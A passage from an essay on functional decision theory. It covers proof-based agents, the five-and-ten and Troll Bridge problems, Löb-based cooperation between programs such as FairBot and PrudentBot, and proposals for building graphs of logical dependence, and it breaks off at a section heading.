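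Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to a 2014 report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They explain it by arguing that Peano arithmetic can never prove that the agent won't choose a particular policy. This claim is a little too strong, because in the five-and-ten problem Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes the $10, and therefore that it doesn't take the $5. The agent still gets the best outcome for which there is a proof.

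However, the repair works only for a program reasoning about its own output. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", and ask the proof search whether "High" (worth 3), "Medium" (worth 2) or "Low" (worth 1) would be best for it. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return "Medium", so it also proves that if it did, the result would be 3, or any other value. The search may therefore recommend "Medium". This is Schwarz's argument from explosion again. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask which output is best for such a program, and ask if a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

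### An optimality theorem

The strongest result about these agents uses provability logic, a simple formal language in which □ means "it is provable that". Modal UDT is the basic program written in this language. Any agent and decision problem written in the language together determine exactly one action and one outcome.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* discusses a theorem that makes these assumptions:

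- There are finitely many acts and outcomes.
- The problem is provably fair, meaning that Peano arithmetic proves that any two agents who choose the same act get the same outcome.
- The agent may add to Peano arithmetic a true axiom chosen to suit the problem.

For every such problem, there is an axiom with which modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent could get.

In the original proof, the extra axiom lists what each act leads to. With this list, the agent can prove that the best act has the best result, and if its axioms are true, it can't be misled into acting on a proof of a better result. The proof is less impressive than it sounds because the axiom more or less gives the agent the answers.

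In the improved version, the agent only needs to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that Peano arithmetic plus this assumption is consistent, and so on up to some number of levels. With enough levels, the axioms settle every question in this language about a particular agent and problem. Nobody has to tell the agent anything about payoffs. The improved result should also hold for agents that use the chicken rule.

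The number of levels depends on the problem. No fixed program is best at every fair problem. For any program, one can design a problem that computes which act the program would choose, then gives the second-best prize for that act and the best prize for any other. This problem is fair because the prize depends only on the act. An agent with stronger axioms might be able to work out what the first program would choose and do something else, but one can design the same kind of problem for that agent too.

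The fairness condition also excludes many predictors. U() may run the agent's program any number of times, as it does in Newcomb's problem above, but problems in which a predictor searches for proofs about the agent are generally not provably fair. Suppose one world rewards an agent if there is a proof that it presses the red button, and another rewards it if there is a proof that it presses the green one. A program that always presses one button easily gets the reward for that button, but no agent that chooses by provability, in the sense of this logic, can get both rewards.

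To get both, the agent would have to behave differently in the two worlds, and Peano arithmetic would have to prove that it does. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would be provable, so all the agent's searches would succeed and it would press the same button in both worlds. A proof that the agent presses different buttons would therefore also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

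*PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* reports a related limit. Even a modal UDT agent that uses stronger axioms at each stage of its search can do worse than a program that always returns the same act, if the predictor works by searching for proofs. So the theorem covers a predictor who runs Fiona's code, but does not always cover one who reasons about the code. It applies even less to the shrewd judge of character, who does neither.

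### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also help agents. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, after reading each other's source code.

Economists and computer scientists had already found a program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects even against a program whose code differs only trivially from its own.

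Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that they would get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". FairBot's definition implies that if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, so both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses essentially the same proof to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

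FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, even though FairBot could safely defect. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, it also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and this absence can't be proved in Peano arithmetic without that assumption.

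| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

(Defecting against CooperateBot may seem mean. Barasz and colleagues compare it to a cold virus that could make you much sicker but doesn't. You wouldn't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting your friends.)

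These results assume that the programs can read each other's code with perfect reliability, that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, and that the searches are unlimited or at least long enough. Barasz and colleagues ask whether the results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". They also found no useful sense in which PrudentBot is the best program. If two programs of this kind act differently against any program of the same kind, some other such program cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

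The most useful result for FDT is probably that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other although they compute different functions. They treat CooperateBot differently, so their outputs don't match on all inputs, but the link between their choices is still provable. When both agents have each other's code, a provable link is a precise alternative to requiring that they compute the same function.

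But FairBot isn't really deciding what to do. It never compares the results of cooperating and defecting, because its programmer has already told it when to cooperate. An agent that does compare results can do badly against another player. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

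### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski describes a problem that the chicken rule and the fixed search order don't solve. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means crossing when Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, the stream is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10.

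Almost everyone believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that Q is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing gets it at least 0, or if the chicken rule makes it cross because it has proved that it won't.
3. If it proved that crossing gets it at least 0, this conflicts with Q, so there is also a proof that it doesn't cross. Either way, then, Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't cross.
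4. But the agent did cross. Peano arithmetic can check the search that led to this, so it also proves that the agent crosses. It is therefore inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. We have shown that if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

The agent can also prove that it gets 0 from the stream, so it takes the stream.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, because the agent is reasoning as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. He doesn't object to the decision not to cross by itself. The bridge's safety depends on the consistency of the agent's own axioms, which the agent can't prove, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't cross.

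The certainty is more harmful in a version with probabilities. The agent now crosses if crossing has the higher expected value or if it gives crossing a probability of zero. The second condition is a form of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of it. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it stays off the bridge even if an explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raises it by 10. A sensible agent would instead weigh the small chance of an explosion against the benefit of crossing. An agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time and then stop once it finds the proof.

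A commenter thinks the reasoning is sane when restated this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I proved that my axioms are consistent, which means they aren't, so I had better not cross. Demski replies that in chess, you have to work out what a move would lead to before you can call it insane. If you assume that only a mad player would make the move, and would play the rest of the game badly, you may avoid a good move merely because you never make it.

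Demski's reply seems right, and it explains what is wrong with treating a proved conditional as a counterfactual. "If the agent crosses, the bridge explodes" is true only because the agent doesn't cross. The agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of bad axioms, much as a simple evidential theorist avoids smoking in the lesion case. Demski concludes that proof-based agents resemble evidential ones, since both add an act to what they know and work out what follows.

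*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* similarly attributes the five-and-ten problem to the use of a logical "if" in place of a counterfactual one. According to the paper, it is impressive that the substitution works as often as it does, and unsurprising that it sometimes fails.

Giving up the chicken rule is hard because some agents need it to avoid spurious proofs. Demski calls this a catch-22. He thinks the solution may be a full account of logical counterfactuals, which FDT lacks. He also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, and that we may have to accept agents that fail at it.

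### Are proof-based agents following FDT?

In his comments on MacAskill's note, Demski offers modal UDT as evidence that FDT can be exact. But he admits that calling modal UDT an example of FDT is a bit awkward, because FDT is supposed to use graphs and modal UDT doesn't.

Modal UDT fits Yudkowsky and Soares's verbal description of FDT. Its choice is the output of a fixed program that refers to itself, and it takes into account every copy it can prove things about.

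Troll Bridge is a reason to distinguish the two theories. Suppose Fiona uses the published formula, with a graph that has no arrow from her decision to the consistency of arithmetic. When she supposes that she crosses, her confidence that arithmetic is consistent doesn't change. If p is the probability that arithmetic is inconsistent, crossing is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, so she crosses as long as p is below one half. The proof-based agent refuses to cross, so the two agents disagree here much as FDT and EDT do about smoking.

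So modal UDT is better described as a relative of FDT that is exact in a limited setting. It shows that a theory in this family can be stated precisely, and it finds by itself some dependencies that FDT needs as an input. It doesn't define what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The optimality theorem doesn't need this, because it compares the agent with other possible agents that could have been put in the same problem.

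Demski and Garrabrant think this outside view also makes the right answer to the five-and-ten problem seem so obvious to us. To imagine putting a different agent into the problem, we must already have divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world has to make that division for itself. They consider that there may be no correct counterfactuals and that agents just invent them, but they don't think this removes the puzzle, since people somehow manage to take the $10.

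The researchers who developed these models didn't claim to have finished them. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein called the proof-based version more complete than the graph version but "still ultimately unsatisfactory". They weren't sure whether a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals existed, or even whether the questions about them were meaningful. They suggested that without one, an AI system might have to work out which decision theory humans would have wanted, though people would first have to trust it to do that well. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems in decision theory.

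Some later work has moved away from agents that need proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier researchers had tried to answer this question for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle there too. *Understanding Trust* instead sketches results for several versions of UDT in which the agent maximises expected utility, so it again needs probabilities for what follows from its choice.

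## Building a graph of logical dependence

Fiona crosses Troll Bridge only because we gave her a graph with no arrow from her choice to the consistency of arithmetic. Leaving that arrow out was easy, since nobody thinks that crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. But FDT's formula takes the whole graph as input, and the right arrows aren't always so obvious. Several people have tried to find a method for drawing them.

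### Two calculators

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that even causal graphs used only for prediction need nodes for mathematical facts.

He begins with an ordinary case. Someone rolls a die, seals copies of the result in two envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. In each place, a helper rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. A graph that includes only the helpers' dice implies that the two totals are independent. But a total of 10 in Mongolia means that the envelope holds at least a 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. The graph needs a node for the first roll, with arrows to both totals.

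Two calculators now take the place of the helpers, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor, so you know everything relevant about their physical state. You haven't worked out the product, but a reliable source says it's either 669,186 or 669,168, which you think are equally likely. On a purely physical graph, nothing you are still unsure of connects the two screens, so they should be independent and have a 50% chance of disagreeing. This is implausible because both calculators are doing the same multiplication.

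Yudkowsky brings this out with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $2.10 if the Mongolian screen shows 669,186 or the Neptunian one shows 669,168. If the screens were independent, the ticket would pay 75% of the time and be worth about $1.58. In fact it always pays, so buying it for $2 is free money. To get this right, the graph needs a node for the product:

Mongolian screen ← 678 × 987 → Neptunian screen

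The node represents our uncertainty about a calculation, and that uncertainty behaves like uncertainty about a common cause. He isn't claiming that numbers physically change what appears on screens.

This argument is convincing, but it is only a small step towards FDT. A causal theorist can add the same node and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because she applies the do operator to her act, not to the node. The argument also gives us arrows from mathematical facts to physical ones, but none from one mathematical fact to another. We could draw the arrows only because we had inspected both calculators and knew what they were computing.

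### Controlling a digit of pi

Eliezer Yudkowsky had told Gary Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing various outputs for the second lets us infer something new about the first. Drescher's February 2010 post, *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, gives a counterexample that shows what can go wrong without a rule for connecting mathematical facts.

In a version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor runs a perfect simulation to see whether Fiona would take only box B on seeing a million dollars in it. The predictor also checks whether some very distant digit of pi is 0, and fills the box if exactly one of these is true. Suppose Fiona sees the million, and somebody will pay her $1 billion if the digit is 0. If she takes one box, she can infer that the digit isn't 0, and if she takes both, she can infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit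 depends on her choice, so she takes both boxes to make it a 0, even though she has no control over pi.

In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky saw two possible solutions. One was to work out which mathematical facts make which others true, and build a graph of them. Drescher asked what the links in the graph would stand for, why they wouldn't form loops, and whether it's coherent for one mathematical fact to cause another. He added that anyone who could answer questions like these wouldn't need the rest of the theory, because they could just ask what payoff would follow from each choice.

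Yudkowsky preferred the other way, which is to treat mathematics learned by observation differently from mathematics worked out by reasoning. Fiona can connect her choice to the digit only because she has seen what's in the box, and the contents of the box are downstream of both:

Fiona's function → Box B ← Digit of pi

When Fiona supposes a different output, the contents of the box change but the digit stays the same. This approach doesn't need a direction of dependence between mathematical facts. Fiona draws inferences between them both ways, as mathematicians do, and the graph's arrows begin where a computation affects something physical.

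The same rule helps when a trustworthy predictor tells Fiona that she and Agent X will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. Agent X might be a piece of paper with "defect" written on it. If the predictor just compared the two choices, the match is a result of both, and Fiona can't change what's on the paper by cooperating. But if Fiona can see from reading two programs that they return the same output, without yet knowing what it is, she can treat them as linked.

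Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold up. If a computer running a theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, it's unclear whether Fiona has learned this by reasoning or by looking at a screen. The predictor could also tell her that the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe mathematically imply a full box, and she would then know it was full without looking. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked a bit ad hoc, and hoped it was a special case of something more elegant.

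### Cutting and forgetting

A more recent attempt is *Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar posted on LessWrong in March 2026. It first addresses how the do operator should work on a logical graph, then how to get the graph.

Its main example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. Fiona was stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people would take her to town only if he expected her to pay him on arrival. Being rescued is worth 1,000 to her, and paying costs her 1. She is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

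Fiona's function → Driver's prediction → Fiona is in town

On a physical graph, an agent can't have observed the effects of an act she hasn't yet performed, since they are in the future. On this graph she can, because "Fiona is in town" is downstream of the node she is about to set. So there are two questions about what setting the node involves. Pearl's operator cuts the arrows that lead into the node, and Fiona could do the same or leave them in place. She must also either keep or forget what she has observed downstream. This gives four possible operators:

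| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the incoming arrows | Paying is worth 999 and refusing 1,000, so she refuses | Paying is worth 999 and refusing 0, so she pays |
| Leave the incoming arrows | Paying is worth 999 and refusing 1,000, so she refuses | Paying is worth 999 and refusing 0, so she pays |

If she keeps her observations, she is in town whichever output she supposes, so paying only costs her 1. (This assumes that the driver sometimes makes mistakes. If he never made any, refusing would contradict what she sees, and its value would be undefined.) If she forgets her observations, she has to work out from her supposed output whether the driver would have picked her up.

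So Fiona has to forget her observations to get FDT's answer. An operator that leaves the arrows in place and keeps the observations is EDT. The operator that cuts the arrows and forgets the observations is similar to a rule in an older post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, under which the agent leaves everything upstream of her output unchanged and recomputes everything downstream. This second operator also gives the same result here as Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, in which Fiona uses an observation only to choose which node to set.

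Hebbar isn't sure whether an agent who forgets should also cut the arrows. The hitchhiker problem can't settle this, but a logical version of XOR Blackmail can distinguish the two options. Very early in her life, Fiona finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Should she burn the money, given that doing so isn't upstream of dying?

For the two operators to disagree, the connection has to run through something upstream of both:

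Burns $10 ← Some earlier fact → Survives

If Fiona leaves the arrows in place and supposes that she burns the money, she infers that the earlier fact is one that keeps her alive, so she burns the money. If she cuts the arrows, she can't infer anything about the earlier fact from burning the money. Burning it would then leave her chance of dying the same and make her $10 poorer, so she keeps it.

We could also draw the graph with the proved statement downstream of both the burning and the dying, as Yudkowsky did with the box. Fiona would then forget the statement under either operator and keep her $10. So her decision depends on both the operator and where we put the statement in the graph.

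Hebbar lists several responses to the case without choosing between them. People with strong evidential intuitions might burn the money. Others might refuse because burning it doesn't cause them to survive, or because they would have wanted to commit to refusing before they found the proof. One could also deny that the case can arise, since it's hard to see how Fiona could deduce such a statement unless her death depended on whether she burned the money. But he allows that a decision theory may have to give the right answer even in an impossible case.

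Forgetting has limits too. When a predictor asks Fiona for $100 because a digit of pi turned out to be odd, the digit doesn't depend on her choice, so she doesn't forget it, and she refuses to pay. Hebbar says an agent following his version of FDT pays in problems like this only if it makes a separate commitment to ignore some of what it has calculated.

### Reading the arrows off probabilities

There are exactly two cases in which a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 are 2 apart: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. It seems natural to say that this is true partly because 27 − 25 = 2, but strange to say the reverse. Hebbar uses an example about these powers to suggest that some mathematical facts cause others, in a sense worth taking seriously. He thinks we can define this sense using conditional independence, as people often do for ordinary causation.

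Two facts A and B are independent given C if

P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given C) × P(B, given C)

Once you know C, learning A doesn't change the probability of B. For example, the two calculator screens are closely related, but once you know the product, seeing one gives you no information about the other. In Drescher's problem, by contrast, Fiona's output and the digit of pi are unrelated until you learn whether the box is full, and then you can learn about either from the other. So you can use probabilities to work out whether a fact is upstream or downstream of two others.

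Hebbar's first proposal is to build the graph from the agent's own probabilities. Any agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for mathematical facts anyway, so she can check which facts are independent given which others and draw the graph to match.

But more than one graph can match. Suppose an observer thinks that Fiona's function is equally likely to return "only B" or "both", and that the prediction has a 99% chance of matching it. She gives a probability of 49.5% to each of the two ways they could match and 0.5% to each of the two ways they could differ. An arrow from the function to the prediction fits these numbers, because 50% × 99% = 49.5%. An arrow from the prediction to the function fits them equally well, by the same sum. Yet the do operator gives opposite advice:

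| Graph | Value of "only B" | Value of "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Function → Prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Prediction → Function | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Adding more variables doesn't automatically help. *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* works through an example with rain, a sprinkler, and wet and slippery ground. A standard textbook method builds a network from the probabilities by adding the variables in any order we choose. If we start with the wet ground, we get an arrow from wet ground to rain.

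Hebbar calls this the biggest obstacle to his view. He answers that real causal graphs have many variables, so if A doesn't cause B, we can probably find a variable that reveals this. *A simple rule for causation*, which he wrote a few weeks earlier, explains that if any variable is related to A but independent of B, then A isn't upstream of B. For example, his laziness on a given day affects whether he carries an umbrella but has nothing to do with rain, so carrying an umbrella isn't upstream of rain. If we look hard for such a variable and don't find one, we can be fairly confident that A is upstream of B.

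This rule gives a sensible answer about MacAskill's Scottish and English predictor. Suppose that Fiona's choice was influenced by a book on decision theory that is equally popular in both countries. The book is related to her choice but not to what is in her passport, so her choice isn't upstream of the prediction. If the predictor simulates her instead, the book is related to both. (Strictly speaking, a book can affect which function Fiona computes but not what a fixed function returns. To test FDT's own node, we'd need other mathematical facts that she was still unsure of.)

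The post mentions two exceptions. A good thermostat cancels out changes in temperature, so a room's earlier temperature is related to the thermostat's output but not to the room's later temperature. The rule would then wrongly imply that the thermostat doesn't affect the room. The rule can also fail if A's only measurable cause is one it shares with B.

This second exception looks serious for FDT. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor's simulation of Fiona stops after comparing the values of the two options, just before it returns one, and the predictor bases the prediction on that comparison. The comparison is then upstream of both Fiona's output and the prediction, and nothing else is upstream of her output. By Hebbar's rule, we can't distinguish this graph from one in which her output is upstream of the prediction. But if Fiona cuts the arrow into her output in this graph, the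 comparison and the prediction stay the same whatever output she supposes, so she takes both boxes. It would be odd if her choice depended on whether the predictor ran the last line of the program.

She could avoid this by leaving the arrows in place, which favors that operator but brings her closer to EDT. She could also treat the comparison and the output as a single node, but then she would need a rule for which steps to combine.

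### Facts one already knows

Fiona's probabilities don't help her build the graph if she already knows the answers. If she gives A a probability of 1, then P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) × P(B) for any B, so A is independent of everything. Once she is certain that she'll take one box, her probabilities fit a graph in which no arrow runs from her function to the prediction.

The agent would have to forget what her function returns while remembering how it's related to the prediction. Hebbar says he has no specific proposal for doing this in general, though there might be "janky ways" to do it in practice, such as restoring her to an earlier state or erasing some of her arguments.

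His second proposal is to give her a logical inductor, the market that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. She could then use its probabilities from a day before it had worked out her output. But by that day it must already have worked out how her output is related to the prediction. Fiona's own calculation takes two lines, whereas it might take a long time to establish that a complicated predictor tracks it. If the market works out the output on day 10 and the relationship on day 1,000, no day is suitable. If several days are suitable, their probabilities may suggest different graphs, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't specify which to use.

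The third proposal doesn't require her to forget anything. It borrows from a way of measuring how much information two strings of symbols share. Let K(X) be the length of the shortest program that prints X. If one program can print both X and Y with less code than two separate programs would need, then X and Y have something in common. Hebbar suggests doing the same with proofs. If L(A) is the length of the shortest proof of A, then A and B are related when

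L(A and B) < L(A) + L(B)

Suppose A takes 100 lines to prove and B takes 120, but the proofs share 80 lines. We can then prove both in 140 lines instead of 220. People are often confident of things they can't prove, so Hebbar would extend this from proofs to heuristic arguments, which support a conclusion without proving it.

A commenter points out that this method can only detect positive dependence. Two facts are negatively dependent if each makes the other less likely, so that P(A and B) is below P(A) × P(B). But a proof of A can't make B harder to prove. Apart from a few symbols to join them, a proof of both never needs to be longer than the two separate proofs combined.

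Applying FDT requires knowing how two facts are related, not just that they are. One predictor might fill box B if Fiona's function returns "only B", while a contrary one fills it if her function returns "both". In either case, the natural way to prove what's in the box includes a proof of what her function returns, so the overlap between the two proofs is about the same. But she should take only box B from the first predictor and both boxes from the second.

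The measure is also symmetric, so we can't get the direction of an arrow from it without further facts. Two proofs about arithmetic will probably share at least a few basic steps, so if any overlap counts, almost everything depends on almost everything else. To avoid this, someone has to specify how much overlap is enough. Hebbar would also want to check that the resulting graphs match his intuitive idea of logical causality.

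### The recipe

Putting this together, Hebbar gives what he calls his best guess at a formulation of FDT. It has four main steps:

1. Write down an intuitive guess about what causes what among the relevant logical facts.
2. Check the guess against your probabilities, and revise it until the two agree. If you already know too much for this, go back to an earlier state or compare arguments by how much they overlap.
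3. To evaluate an output, forget everything you have observed downstream of it, cut the arrows leading into it (unless you prefer the other operator), and condition on it.
4. Never update on observations.

The last step is meant to prevent double counting. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. On one popular view, she should think tails twice as likely as heads whenever she wakes. Suppose that at each waking someone offers her a bet that wins her $1 on tails and loses her $3 on heads. If she also reasons that her decision settles what she does on both wakings, she counts the tails winnings twice and values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about 33 cents. Taking the bet actually loses her an average of 50 cents per coin toss. She gets the right value if she keeps the probability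 of tails at one half and counts both wakings.

An agent who never updates on observations may still update on logical arguments to some extent. Hebbar therefore needs a boundary between working something out in one's head and reading the answer off a calculator, and he calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly. Drescher had questioned much the same distinction sixteen years earlier with his theorem prover.

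Hebbar says that a proper formalization would remove the first step, the guess. That would be a big change, because the guess can determine the answer. In the example with two variables, one person might start with an arrow from the function to the prediction, and another with the reverse arrow. Each would find that her arrow fits her probabilities and keep it, but one would take one box and the other would take both. The recipe is still better than the published formula, which has no test that a graph could fail. An arrow from Fiona's choice to a prediction based on her passport would probably fail the recipe's test.

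### Whether anything is upstream in mathematics

Some critics doubt that there is a correct graph for such a recipe to find. One argument is that the question we ask determines which mathematical facts are upstream. Take 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and 7336 − 1048 = 6288. If we ask what an adding machine would have shown had the arithmetic been different, we naturally change the sum and let the subtraction follow. For a shopkeeper who works out change by subtracting, we would change the subtraction and let the sum follow, so no rule based on the mathematics alone would suit both questions.

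If this is right, the sceptic argues, it still doesn't follow that people can get any advice they like out of FDT by choosing a convenient graph. A method for building graphs can be vague and rely on common sense without allowing every answer. An agent could have standards for building a graph to suit the question in front of her, even if no single graph is correct for all questions. But FDT's defenders would still have to say what those standards are, and two agents with different standards might disagree about what FDT recommends.

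Another critic thinks FDT has the direction of explanation backwards. An engineer asked to build a machine that squares numbers starts with the function, so the function helps explain what the machine does. But evolution and experience produced Fiona's brain, which responds in certain ways to certain inputs, and we describe those responses with a function only afterwards.

The same critic suggests using dependence between computations instead of between mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor's program runs Fiona's program and fills the box if the answer is "only B". The direction of dependence is then clear, because the predictor's program uses the output of Fiona's and not the other way round. To find out what would happen if she returned "both", we replace her program's answer with "both" wherever another program uses it, and run the rest as usual. This doesn't involve a false mathematical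 statement, since we are running an altered program.

Replacing a program's output wherever it is used is as definite as Pearl's operator on a physical graph, but it covers fewer cases than FDT is meant to. A predictor who proves what Fiona's program returns may never run it, so there is no output to replace. The two calculators don't use each other's output either. To link them, we have to recognize that they are doing the same multiplication, so we again need to know when two systems compute the same thing.

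A purely physical graph may seem less obscure, but it can still require impossible suppositions. Hebbar imagines three simulations of a deterministic agent in identical circumstances. Each copy may press a button. If at least two press, the agent gets $1,000, and if exactly one presses, she loses $1. The copies always act alike, so it's impossible for exactly one to press. But when a CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press considers pressing, she supposes that she alone would press and lose $1, so she doesn't press. Hebbar concedes that FDT also relies on impossible suppositions, though he finds CDT's supposition here much less reasonable. An FDT agent would at least suppose that all three copies do the same thing.

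## How complete a decision theory has to be

Hebbar's three copies show that CDT also involves some awkward suppositions. FDT's defenders can therefore fairly ask what their theory lacks that its rivals have. The answer depends on what we want from a decision theory. We might want:

1. a definition of every term in its rule
2. a single answer to each of the standard puzzles
3. a method for getting the rule's inputs from evidence
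4. a way for someone with limited time and computing power to follow it
5. a theorem that gives us some reason to accept it.

Alphabetical decision theory meets the first four perfectly, and nobody should follow it. So meeting them isn't enough to make a theory right, but a theory that fails the first or second may not give any advice to assess. This is roughly how the three theories do:

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
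|---|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Yes, in several competing versions | Yes, for acts with a probability above zero | No |
| One answer to each puzzle | Usually | Usually, though people dispute the smoking lesion | If it's clear what depends on the agent's function |
| Inputs from evidence | Yes, for causal structure | Yes, except for some beliefs about one's own acts | Only proposals |
| Usable by a limited agent | Roughly | Roughly | Roughly, in easy cases |
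| Supporting theorem | Joyce's | Joyce's | None, though modal UDT has one |

CDT gets a "usually" in the second row because of cases like the one that gave *Cheating Death in Damascus* its title. A man in Damascus can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people very well, is waiting in whichever city she expects him to choose. The more confident he becomes that he'll flee, the better staying looks to a causal theorist, and vice versa. Causal theorists have proposed several extra rules for such cases, but they don't all agree on which to use. FDT has no trouble with this case. Death will probably be wherever he goes, so he should stay if the journey costs anything.

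Judged strictly, no theory does well in the fourth row, because all three assume probabilities that no real person could calculate. Causal and evidential theorists can say that their theories describe an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, whom everyone else approximates as best they can. This idealisation is harder to use for FDT, because an agent with unlimited computing power already knows what her function returns, so she would have to suppose something impossible to consider any other output.

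### What the rivals take as given

A causal theorist also needs a graph before she can use the do operator, and CDT doesn't supply one, but she can often find out which arrows belong in it. To learn whether smoking causes cancer, we could in principle assign people at random to smoke or not, and see whether the smokers get more cancer. Random assignment stops the lesion from influencing who smokes, just as the do operator removes that influence in the graph. We can't test the arrows FDT draws from a mathematical function's output this way, because we can't assign outputs to a function at random.

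Someone replying on LessWrong to a recent attack on FDT argues that causal graphs have almost the same problem, because Pearl's definitions are fairly circular. Pearl explains causes in terms of interventions, and it's hard to define an intervention without mentioning causes. That may be right, but people who disagree about the definition can still run the same trial and accept its result. FDT's defenders have no similar way to settle whether a shrewd judge of character depends on Fiona's function.

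An evidential theorist needs no graph, but she needs probabilities for her own acts, and she can't use the usual formula to condition on an act she is certain she won't perform. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says this isn't a serious problem for EDT, because many philosophers reject the assumption that a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. They treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Fiona can't borrow this solution as it stands, because the outputs she rejects are contradictions, not just possible acts with probability zero. On Karl Popper's axioms for basic conditional probabilities, for example, everything is certain given a contradiction, so she would face explosion again.

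Demski's comparison with subjective probability is a good reply to anyone who thinks a decision theory must supply all its own inputs. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and they don't expect their theory to fix the probabilities that describe a problem. But they do have rules about which beliefs are consistent and how to revise them, and under suitable conditions people who start with different probabilities come to agree as they get more evidence. Fiona, though, may never get evidence that tests her beliefs about the outputs she rejects, as Garrabrant found with the program that keeps choosing 5.

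Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT needs impossible suppositions, as FDT does. Schwarz objects that they discuss only Pearl's version of CDT, which he considers sketchy compared with the others. He thinks that even Pearl's version plausibly avoids impossible suppositions, and that those of Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms certainly do. Someone on LessWrong replied that Lewis has to say which world is closest to ours, and that it's fair to ask whether there's any fact about that. So causal theorists have to defend a vague notion of similarity, but the worlds they compare are at least possible.

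A better comparison may be with the randomised tests that people routinely use in computer science to check whether a large number is prime. In a common test, a number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing each round. If a number passes ten rounds, we should be very confident that it's prime, because a number that isn't prime would have less than one chance in a million of passing them all. A LessWrong commenter notes that if the number is in fact prime, this reasoning supposes a mathematical falsehood, namely that it isn't prime. People accept the reasoning anyway, but they make the supposition while they're still unsure about the number. The example therefore shows that probabilities under a false mathematical supposition can make sense, but not that they still do once we know the supposition is false.

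### How settled CDT and EDT are

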